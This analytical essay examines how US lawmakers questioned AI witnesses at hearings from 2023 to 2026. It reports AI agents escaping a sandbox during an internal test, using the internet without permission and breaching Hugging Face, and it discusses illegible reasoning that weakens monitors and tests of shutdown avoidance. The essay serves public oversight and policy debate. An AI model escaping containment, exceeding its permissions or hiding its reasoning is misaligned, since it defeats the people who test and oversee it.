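Congress had created no such examiner by July 2026, although a Senate subcommittee had begun holding hearings on AI oversight in May 2023. Perhaps lawmakers didn't understand what they were supposed to oversee. At the first hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked three witnesses to assume that "Many Members of Congress do not understand artificial intelligence," that Congress might rush to regulate it anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it to kill everyone. He then asked what rules they would write if they were king or queen for a day.

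Kennedy may have believed all of this, or he may just have wanted lively answers. Nobody can tell from the transcript.

### What a senator's question can show

Senators often rely on their staff to prepare for a hearing. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, describes a song her staff had asked an AI system to write, but she isn't sure which system they used. Senators also ask questions to get an answer on the record. That is presumably why Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican and a lawyer, asked OpenAI's Sam Altman whether someone harmed by the company's product could sue. Altman replied that this was beyond his legal expertise.

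Lawmakers meant some of their questions at AI hearings for voters. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, publicised his questions on the day he asked them. *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025), published by the office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, did the same for hers.

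Committees also choose the subject and the witnesses. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) said the hearing would examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed innovation. All four witnesses came from technology companies. A hearing like this can't show whether senators would have found an industry critic persuasive.

Hearings are good evidence of what witnesses told senators and which points the senators pursued. In May 2023, each senator had seven minutes, so asking about one danger meant leaving out another. The public record is also incomplete because senators had met some of the witnesses privately.

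### Three beliefs in six hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings that the subcommittee held under the title "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. They included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, on subjects ranging from general regulation to journalism and election deepfakes. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then coded what people said, usually in passages of about three lines, to find beliefs that kept recurring. According to Leach, industry witnesses often expressed three beliefs, which senators then adopted:

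- AI will bring enormous benefits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the value of building human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the US stock market.
- Nobody can stop AI's development. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, compared it to a gold rush and said he did not expect a pause.
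- American AI expresses American values. Rijul Gupta, the head of the AI company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven rules.

Leach argues that people who hold these beliefs will tend to see AI's present harms as worth accepting and strict limits as futile or un-American.

She also found that senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI was working on tools that might one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without saying that no system could do it yet. But he may not have got the idea from Altman's testimony, because he had mentioned "the promises of curing cancer" in his opening statement in May, before Altman spoke.

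Some of Leach's other quotations look different in context. She quotes Dick Durbin on AI's "enormous" potential but stops just before he calls the danger "profound, as well". She quotes Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, saying he is excited about the future, but omits his next sentence, about the destructiveness of recent technologies. Booker also said there was no way to put the AI genie back in the bottle. Leach pairs this with a similar remark by Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, but Dally testified two hearings later, so Booker can't have taken the phrase from him there.

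Booker thought a pause was unrealistic, partly because he saw no body that could enforce one, but he still wanted enforceable safety rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed an open letter calling for a pause, agreed that it was unrealistic. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, but he then asked whether the United States should follow the EU's approach to regulation.

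Leach's study is one person's interpretation, and she was looking for signs of industry influence. She gives representative quotations rather than counts, so readers can't tell how common each belief was. Her account of the witnesses is also inconsistent. She says they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and in one place she counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants. But her table lists 21 people and labels only eight solely as technology industry. Three more have mixed labels, including Marcus, who spent much of his testimony criticising big technology companies.

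Leach also believes that AI models only copy patterns and don't learn or understand. Anyone who accepts this will see most claims about AI's future abilities as hype. This view is contestable, and harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have escaped a sandbox through previously unknown security flaws. Her evidence still shows that senators repeated hopeful claims about AI without asking for much proof, but it doesn't show that the industry taught them to.

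### Three proposals in May 2023

At the first hearing, senators could compare three approaches side by side:

| Witness | Proposal | Some of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | A new agency that licenses powerful AI models, with safety tests and independent audits | Graham called a licence "the simplest way"; Hirono could not picture a scheme that covered so much |
| Christina Montgomery, IBM | Rules for particular uses, enforced mainly by existing regulators | Graham was baffled that she saw no need for an agency; Coons said existing regulators lacked resources and powers |
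| Marcus | A safety review like the FDA's before wide release, and an agency that can recall products | Kennedy called the review "a good one" but wasn't sure he agreed |

Graham compared AI to a nuclear power plant, which nobody may build without a licence. When Montgomery resisted the idea of an agency, Graham said he couldn't understand her position on "the most transformative technology maybe ever". She later told Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had also concluded that Congress needed an agency because it could never keep up with technology on its own.

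Hirono questioned both main proposals. She told Montgomery that rules for particular uses would not be enough, because the same AI tool could write a joke or help with election fraud. She also doubted that Congress could design a licence for something so vast. Altman answered that he wanted licences for more capable future systems, not for the models of 2023.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law should define what it regulates. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He thought a threshold based on capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, would be more accurate. Ossoff then asked whether the law should forbid AI from having a dangerous ability or only forbid people from using it, which is essentially the choice between regulating AI models and regulating their uses.

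Senators also made useful points about institutional problems, which people can understand without knowing how a neural network works. Hawley argued that industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, said Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

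Lawmakers were less sure about the technology. Hawley described the open letter as calling for a moratorium on any further AI development, and Marcus had to explain that it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman answered about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that unemployment wasn't Altman's worst fear and that Altman hadn't told them what was. Altman then said he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but didn't explain how.

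By the end of the hearing, Blumenthal had said that the dangers of more capable AI might be closer than many people realized, so he may have understood more than his question about jobs suggested.

### Social media in the foreground, agents in the background

Nine of the 13 senators who spoke in May 2023 mentioned social media, and many described it as a failure they did not want to repeat. This led to questions about misinformation, privacy and children. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place, and said the tweet sent voters to an invented address. Her example was relevant to elections, but a person would still have to post the text.

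Altman warned that AI "is not social media" and needed a different response. But he also encouraged senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said people had a great deal of control over it. Montgomery called AI "just a tool". Describing AI as a tool draws attention to the people using it and away from what it might do by itself.

Witnesses mentioned AI systems that can take actions. Marcus told Hirono that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, an early AI agent that other developers had built after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT. Auto-GPT could use the internet and write code, and Marcus wanted an outside agency to check such products for cybersecurity risks. Hirono said she was running out of time and turned to Montgomery. When Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". Kennedy asked him to send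 more information, then asked whether he would be qualified to run the new agency.

Graham came closer to the subject when he asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target. Altman said it could, but that nobody should allow it. With more time, senators might have asked how a developer would stop an agent from escaping a test. They understandably neglected the subject, since Auto-GPT was new and unreliable and many people were already using chatbots. Still, witnesses had warned Congress of the danger more than three years before the Hugging Face breach.

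### The closed AI Insight Forums

Later in 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues also organised nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, to learn about AI from more than 150 invited experts. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates.

Hawley called the closed-door AI forum for senators a "giant cocktail party" for big tech. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that technology billionaires were lobbying Congress in private without facing questions. The strongest argument for privacy is that senators may find it easier to admit confusion without cameras, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what senators learned or whom they believed. The organisers published participants' written statements, which don't show how anyone responded to them.

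Schumer said that when he asked the guests at the first forum whether government should have a role in regulating AI, they all raised their hands. The question was so general that we can learn almost nothing from their answers about what they wanted the government to do. Altman and Montgomery could both have said yes to it in May, though they disagreed about whether to create an agency.

In May 2024 Schumer and his colleagues published a policy roadmap calling for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research. They left most of the details of regulation to Senate committees. Civil society groups replied with a "shadow report" in which they accused the senators of favouring the industry and doing too little about harms that AI was already causing. The roadmap is better evidence of the senators' priorities than the forums are, because the senators put their names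 to it.

### Altman's return in May 2025

When Altman next testified to Congress, in May 2025, the main subject was how to beat China. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) describes the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted to remove barriers to AI. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also emphasised American competitiveness. "Let's allow these people to do what they do best," she said, according to the committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*.

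Altman no longer wanted the licensing he had recommended two years earlier, though accounts differ on what he rejected. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that he called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. According to thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he was describing a requirement for government approval. A company can oppose government approval and still test its own models, so the second account seems more consistent with Altman's 2023 statement to senators that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it.

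Altman's change of position is hard to explain by his earlier reasoning. In 2023 he wanted licences because AI would become more powerful, and by 2025 it had. He had already cited China in 2023 as a reason not to slow American companies too much, but not as a reason to give up licensing. thezvi guesses that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a different political mood.

Cruz claimed after the hearing that all four witnesses had agreed a "heavy-handed regulatory approach" would be disastrous, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. But the witnesses disagreed about a lighter measure. When Cantwell asked whether AI needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the witnesses from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to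 the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

### Cruz's comparison with the early internet

Cruz opened the hearing with a historical argument for light regulation. He said that Congress deregulated telecommunications in the 1990s and temporarily stopped states from taxing the internet, and that American productivity, investment and exports then grew rapidly while Europe regulated heavily and fell behind. He wanted to treat AI the same way, starting with a "regulatory sandbox", which usually lets companies try new products under relaxed rules.

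This history is partly right. American productivity did grow unusually fast in the late 1990s, and many of the world's largest internet companies are American. But Congress also passed laws that affected the internet. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made established phone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors. Cruz said the 1998 tax moratorium was for ten years, but it was originally for three. Congress passed it in a statute that also restricted the personal information websites could collect from children under 13.

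The 1996 Act also contained Section 230, which protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. At the 2023 hearing, senators from both parties treated this period as a warning, though Cruz would hold it up as a model two years later. Durbin said the government had given the platforms breathing space and that he wasn't happy with the outcome. "Me, either," Altman replied. Graham described a mother who could not sue after bullying on an app led to her child's suicide.

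Cruz's comparison with Europe is also weaker evidence than he suggested. He said the American and European economies were almost identical in size in 1993 and that America's is now more than 50 per cent larger. The gap is much smaller after adjusting for differences in prices, and America's population has grown faster. Cruz himself attributed part of America's growth to shale oil and gas. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi blamed burdensome rules for holding back technology companies, but he also blamed fragmented markets and a shortage of venture capital. Regulation probably explains some of Europe's weakness in technology, but comparing the size of the two economies doesn't show how much.

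Cruz could have cited Kapoor and Narayanan's example of computer worms, which people dealt with through better security. But light regulation works best when people notice harm quickly and can repair it. Durbin told the 2023 hearing that the abuse of children on social media had gone almost two decades without the committee's attention. If AI develops as quickly as Cruz hopes, a similar delay would be much more dangerous.

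### Reports and surveys as a check

Documents that officials write over several months can show whether the hearings gave a misleading impression. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, searched for state committees set up to study AI and found them in 31 American states, 18 of which had published reports. They coded the benefits and risks in those reports and compared the risks with a large catalogue drawn from academic research.

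The state reports called for balanced, responsible policy but consistently emphasised benefits more than risks. They often discussed risks briefly and vaguely, and treated each one separately. This supports Leach's finding about optimism, and the seven-minute limit at a Senate hearing can't explain the optimism in the reports. But the reports don't show how much individual legislators know. Some of the committees belonged to the executive branch, and a report can omit a danger because its authors disagreed about it. Migineishvili and colleagues also used academic research as their standard, and academics may give risks more attention than a government can.

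Surveys provide more direct evidence of officials' views than hearings do. In *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI*, Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. Many said they felt unprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, though a majority supported government oversight. Members of Congress may be better informed because they have more staff and easier access to experts.

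Lawmakers who feel informed can also be wrong. A more useful survey would ask them factual questions, such as whether a developer can recall an open-weight model or whether an AI agent can cause harm before its release. Their answers would show more about their assumptions than another hearing would.

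## What the hearings of 2026 show

Until the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, lawmakers had no famous case of an AI agent doing harm before its release. House members held sessions on AI in April and June, and the Senate and New York City held theirs after the breach. The later questions were different, but a handful of hearings with different subjects and witnesses can't establish a trend. A comparison with 2023 is one reading of selected exchanges.

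### Questions before the breach

On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Many of the questions concerned uses of AI, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers might be giving sensitive government data to chatbots. Regulating how AI is used suits that problem, because the agency that employs the workers knows which data are sensitive and can forbid the practice.

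William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal for AI systems to create pornographic images from someone's likeness. The Take It Down Act of 2025 had already made it a crime to publish such images without the person's consent, but not to create them. Because a court can't punish an AI system, Congress would have to decide whether to act against the person who requests the image or the company whose model produces it.

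John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. His fear has some basis, because developers train models to refuse some requests, and a buyer may not discover which ones until it needs to make them. It raises the practical questions of who decides what a military system refuses and how the military can test it. By June the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over a similar limit, on surveillance of Americans.

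Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us, though he wanted the government to fund research into how the models work. Crane could have tested that belief by asking Atkinson what early sign would change his mind.

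The House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity met on 4 June, two days after President Trump's order on voluntary testing. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) contains the transcript. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican in the chair, said a model that finds security flaws is an advantage in the right hands and a weapon in the wrong ones. He also mentioned software that "plans and acts on its own", but as a new target for hackers. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded group, likewise spoke of agents in the hands of a defender or an attacker. Both spoke as if a person directs the agent. About a week earlier, staff at OpenAI, one of the Forum's six members, had seen agents using the internet without permission, though Meserole may not have known.

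Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, asked about an autonomous agent that protects a city's water supply from hackers. If it mistakes a healthy computer for an infected one, shuts off access and causes a breakdown, who is responsible under current law? Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said he didn't know. He also wasn't sure what a community with little money could do about it.

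She assumed that liability would deal with the harm, and her question is hard to answer because the example has no attacker. Guariglia, who answered it, is a specialist in surveillance. A lawyer who handles injury claims could have explained that residents might sue the city or the software company for negligence, but that American cities are often partly immune from such suits and the company's contract might make the city pay. The answer would still have been uncertain, so Guariglia's reply was more informative than a confident one would have been.

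Ramirez also asked how Congress could make good decisions when most cyberattacks on critical infrastructure go unreported. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had not yet finished its rule on reporting them. That rule is meant for organisations that suffer attacks, so it would not by itself require a developer to report that its own agents had attacked someone else.

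Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, thought the country was lucky that Anthropic had warned the government and other companies about its Mythos model before making it widely available, since nothing had forced it to. He asked what would happen if the next developer sold such a model to Vladimir Putin. American sanctions and export rules would probably already forbid that sale, but Magaziner was right that no law required developers to give defenders a head start. He also asked whether the voluntary vetting in Trump's order should be mandatory.

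Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, preferred the voluntary version because defenders need the best models quickly and open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Magaziner replied that some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him Mythos found thousands of flaws they hadn't known about. They were debating approval before release, which would not have protected against the agents that got out of a test five weeks later.

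Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked how a rural hospital or water district could keep up when AI finds flaws faster than a small staff can repair them. Repairing flaws is the resilience approach that Kapoor and Narayanan favour, and it suits the technology because neither a criminal nor a runaway agent can exploit a repaired flaw. Cable said that people had fixed only 6 per cent, or about 90, of 1,500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed with Mythos's help.

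### The Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing

On 30 September, Josh Hawley chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Roll Call reports that he compared AI agents to ordinary products, saying that if recklessly built agents crash a hospital's emergency room, their makers should be responsible.

Product liability generally applies to things a company has put on the market. The comparison therefore works for an agent sold to a hospital but poorly for the research model mainly responsible in July, which OpenAI had not sold to anyone. An older English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), is closer. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, and the judges made the mill owner pay, although he had not been careless himself, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped.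 That reasoning would cover an experiment that was never for sale. American courts apply a narrower rule to unusually dangerous activities, and they would have to decide whether a hacking test with the safeguards off is one.

Hawley's conclusion that the maker should pay doesn't depend on calling an agent a product. But the comparison could lead him to write a law that applies only once an agent is sold.

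Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that slowing AI development could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not do the same. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, was more certain: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Both treated AI as a strategic asset. Theirs is a serious argument against a long pause, but most of the measures before the subcommittee would not pause development. A duty to run existing monitors during hacking tests would require some computing power, and a duty to report a break-in some paperwork. Ernst herself wanted stronger safeguards alongside continued development.

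Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, challenged the premise by asking why a government that restricts the internet and social media so severely would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its own economy. It is a good question, because Ernst's certainty about Beijing needs some evidence. China's 2023 rules already require companies to assess the security of some public AI services before launch. But the rules don't apply to AI that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public, which is much the same gap as in Western laws. Beijing may also want to control agents without being able to.

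Gallego then asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in ways that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. Liu reports that he was referring to an OpenAI model studied the year before, whose reasoning was not entirely in English and could not be fully understood.

Developers monitor agents partly by reading their written reasoning. This record has become only partly illegible so far, since investigators could still read the reasoning behind the July breach. But when Gallego asked how anyone could monitor systems that stop writing legibly, Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable solution. Training another model to translate would be "very brittle", because people could not check the translation.

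Congress could require developers to preserve readable reasoning, as Hobbhahn recommended. If unreadable reasoning proves cheaper or more effective, developers that voluntarily avoid it will fall behind those that use it. A common rule would remove that disadvantage within the United States, but foreign developers could ignore it.

The hearing's title covered two problems: agents that attack on their own and criminals who use agents to attack. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Small utilities can copy that defence at almost no cost, but it does not help a developer notice that its own agents have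 left a test environment.

### Ten hours in New York

On 5 October, all 51 members of the New York City Council met as one committee to question AI companies. The session lasted just over ten hours, and 106 people spoke, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked some of the hardest questions.

Before the New York City Council's hearing, Menin said she wanted to ask how a kill switch would work and whether it would be effective, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. These were sensible questions, although the council had already drafted a bill requiring a kill switch. The answers depend on the model, because Google, Meta and OpenAI have all published open-weight models as well as hosting others. It would have been more precise to ask each company which of its models it could stop everywhere,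 how long that would take and which employee could give the order. OpenAI wrote in a letter to the council that it tests its models, strengthens security and monitors for failures of its safeguards, but those measures don't explain how it would shut a model down.

Menin also asked about legal liability when an AI model causes serious financial harm or death, and the lack of direct answers frustrated her, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Google's Alice Friend told the council that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". That is true of a fraudster who uses a chatbot, but it doesn't settle who pays when an agent breaks into a company without anyone intending it, since the hacking laws depend on intent. The witnesses had reason to be careful because they were under oath and a nonprofit had sued OpenAI over exactly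 this six days earlier. Still, a company can say the law is unsettled without admitting anything. If Friend's line was the fullest answer Menin got, she was right to call it indirect.

The third question was about the probability of catastrophe. Menin concluded that none of the four companies could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening" and called the answers "troubling at best". The companies have a better excuse here, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the risk of extinction can't be quantified, and that a percentage only makes a guess look like mathematics. Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, was also relying on judgement when he told the same hearing that he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI.

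People can say what they believe about a risk even if they can't measure it. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going really badly at 25 per cent. A witness who knew of that figure and told the council nothing would have been withholding information, even if the figure is only an opinion.

Menin could also have asked for the parts of the calculation that companies can measure. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 risky tests a year, an agent escapes in 1 of every 500, and the monitors miss 5 per cent of escapes. The developer should expect four escapes a year and one undetected escape every five years. Nobody can estimate from experience how often an undetected escape would end in disaster, so the final probability remains unknown. But companies have records of the number of tests and known escapes, and refusing to give those figures would be evasion. Engineers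 in the 1970s estimated the chance of a nuclear meltdown in a similar way, from the failure rates of pumps and valves, although they had much better data on those parts than anyone has on agents.

Jumaane Williams, the city's elected Public Advocate, instead asked the companies which guardrail they would resist most strongly, and why. The question implied that lawmakers should aim for that level, according to his office's press release (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). It is a clever question because it makes a company reveal what it fears, but companies fight pointless rules as well as effective ones. Their resistance shows how much a rule would burden them, which is a poor guide to how much it would improve safety.

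Williams also cited a conversation in which he had asked Anthropic's Claude how far an AI system might go to preserve itself. A chatbot's reply is weak evidence, because the model was trained on extensive human speculation about the subject and can repeat it. Tests in which agents have a real opportunity to avoid shutdown would be better evidence. Anthropic's witness, Logan Graham, leads the team that looks for such dangers.

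China also came up in New York, where Menin asked how to balance developing frontier AI models against the race with China. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, answered that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, could become an adversary more powerful than China. No senator had made this point as directly to Peters or Ernst five days earlier.

### What changed after 2023

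The table compares the first Senate hearing of 2023 with the sessions of 2026.

| Subject | May 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | A witness raised Auto-GPT; the senator was short of time and moved on | The Senate gave them a whole hearing |
| Danger before release | Altman suggested testing whether a model could escape; nobody pursued it | Senators examined a breach that began in an internal test |
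| Incidents | Senators mostly discussed past harm from social media | Lawmakers in both chambers asked about attacks that nobody reports |
| Liability | Senators asked whether victims could sue AI companies | Ramirez asked who answers for an autonomous system's mistake |
| China | A reason not to slow down too much | A leading argument against a pause, which Gallego disputed |

Richard Blumenthal was among those who took part in both years. In 2023 he suggested that Altman's fear of superhuman AI might really be about jobs. At the 2026 hearing he promoted his bill with Hawley on testing advanced AI. The bill lists loss of control among the incidents to evaluate, and it also covers harm to labour markets, his earlier concern.

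Menin's questions changed even more. In October 2024 she questioned officials from the city's technology office about AI tools that city agencies used. She told them it was "shocking" that they didn't want to write rules on responsible AI use for fear the rules would become outdated, according to citymeetings.nyc's *council member julie menin questions oti on ai governance and responsible use* (2024). She said rules need not be rigid. Two years later she was asking developers about catastrophe. The officials' worry about outdated rules also applies to her own bills.

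These shifts don't prove that lawmakers understand AI better, because a hearing about a hacked company will produce questions about hacking whatever the members knew beforehand. Other legislators continued to work on how AI is used, with good reason. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes a New York State Senate hearing in January on AI in "consequential or high-risk contexts". Its six panels included workers' representatives and organisations that deploy AI, both of which can describe harm in the workplace better than a frontier developer can.

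The lawmakers' questioning is still weakest on internal use. At the September hearing, a witness, Hobbhahn, rather than a lawmaker, recommended evaluations during development and internal use. None of the exchanges described here dealt with who inside a company may continue a test after an alarm, the decision that mattered most at OpenAI. Nor did anyone ask how many risky tests run without a monitor, though a senator needs no technical training to ask either question.

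### Who explains AI to lawmakers

What lawmakers learn depends heavily on who testifies. In June, one of the four witnesses worked for Google and another for a group that frontier developers fund. When Ogles asked how to regulate AI without falling behind China, Google's Sandra Joyce said this was the work of "our generation" and that American leadership mattered, but she didn't name any rules.

No AI developer testified in September. Hawley said he had invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it received the invitation on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in the preceding weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, though the company could have offered someone else.

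New York got more witnesses by threatening to compel them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council raised the possibility of subpoenas, Menin said, while Meta had confirmed earlier. SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and the city began legal action. None of the four companies that appeared sent its chief executive. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists their witnesses as Graham, who leads a technical team, and three people who work on policy. Policy staff can explain what a company supports but may not know why an engineer let a test continue.

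Former employees filled some of the gap. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that they described companies racing to build technology the companies don't know how to control. These former employees know how the companies work, but they left because they were worried, so they are not typical of the staff. Menin also invited current employees to come forward confidentially. According to Shore News Network, one of the council's bills would protect workers who report AI dangers, and another would give members of the public 25 per cent of any money the city recovers from their complaints. The reward could bring in useful complaints as well as many weak ones.

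Independent evaluators were the most useful witnesses at the September hearing because they had studied agents themselves. But three of the five witnesses led organisations that work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI, and the compulsory embedded evaluations that Hobbhahn recommended would create work for groups like his. The METR president's testimony about the July breach also depended on the records that OpenAI had chosen to share with investigators.

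The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, explains laws and policy options to members of Congress without recommending any. Before a hearing, it could tell a senator that the federal hacking law requires intent, or that a developer can't recall an open-weight model. But it can't demand a company's logs, and it doesn't test AI models. From 1972, Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote long technical studies. The office had about 140 permanent staff when Congress closed it in 1995, which saved roughly $20 million a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, formed a science and technology team in 2019 that now does some of this work.

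The government's main testers of AI models work for the administration. In June Magaziner asked which agency should vet the models and mentioned the Treasury, the Commerce Department and CISA. Meserole avoided choosing one but said whoever vetted the models would need real expertise, and he praised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. If Congress relies on that centre for technical advice, it will depend on the executive branch it is supposed to oversee.

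### Plans for the next Congress

At the April roundtable, Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put common-sense guardrails in place. His party will have a chance to do so in January, when it takes control of both chambers and Hawley loses his power to call hearings as a chairman.

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants a select committee to bring together the Senate's work on AI. In November he was withholding his endorsement in the contest to lead Senate Democrats and pressing both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Van Hollen supported the idea and spoke of a joint committee, which would include House members. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse it. Ted Cruz said that taking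 the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

Cruz has an obvious interest in keeping jurisdiction over AI, but existing committees do know their own fields, such as banking or labour. None of them is responsible for a danger that starts inside an AI developer and falls outside those fields. A select committee could take on that job if it had subpoena power and permanent technical staff, but without them it would mostly add another set of hearings.

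Congress created a similar committee in 1946, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could send bills to both chambers and had a legal right to full and current information from the agency that ran the nuclear programme. Its members became far more expert than most of their colleagues. They also became so committed to promoting nuclear power that critics stopped trusting them to question its safety, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. Members of an AI committee would face the same temptation to promote the technology they oversee, particularly if they regarded American leadership as part of their job.

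Three House Democrats have launched an AI Safety and Innovation caucus, an informal group that cannot approve bills. House Democrats have also proposed a package of AI measures. Hickenlooper's priorities are strong third-party evaluation, national security and clear rules that hold AI companies accountable, while other Democrats are considering safety standards and data centre regulation. Many of the pending bills on kill switches, liability and pre-release review have sponsors from both parties, who could reintroduce them if they lapse in January.

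Overriding a veto by President Trump would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a bill he opposes would need many Republican votes. Cruz, who argued for light regulation in 2025, said in November that he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.
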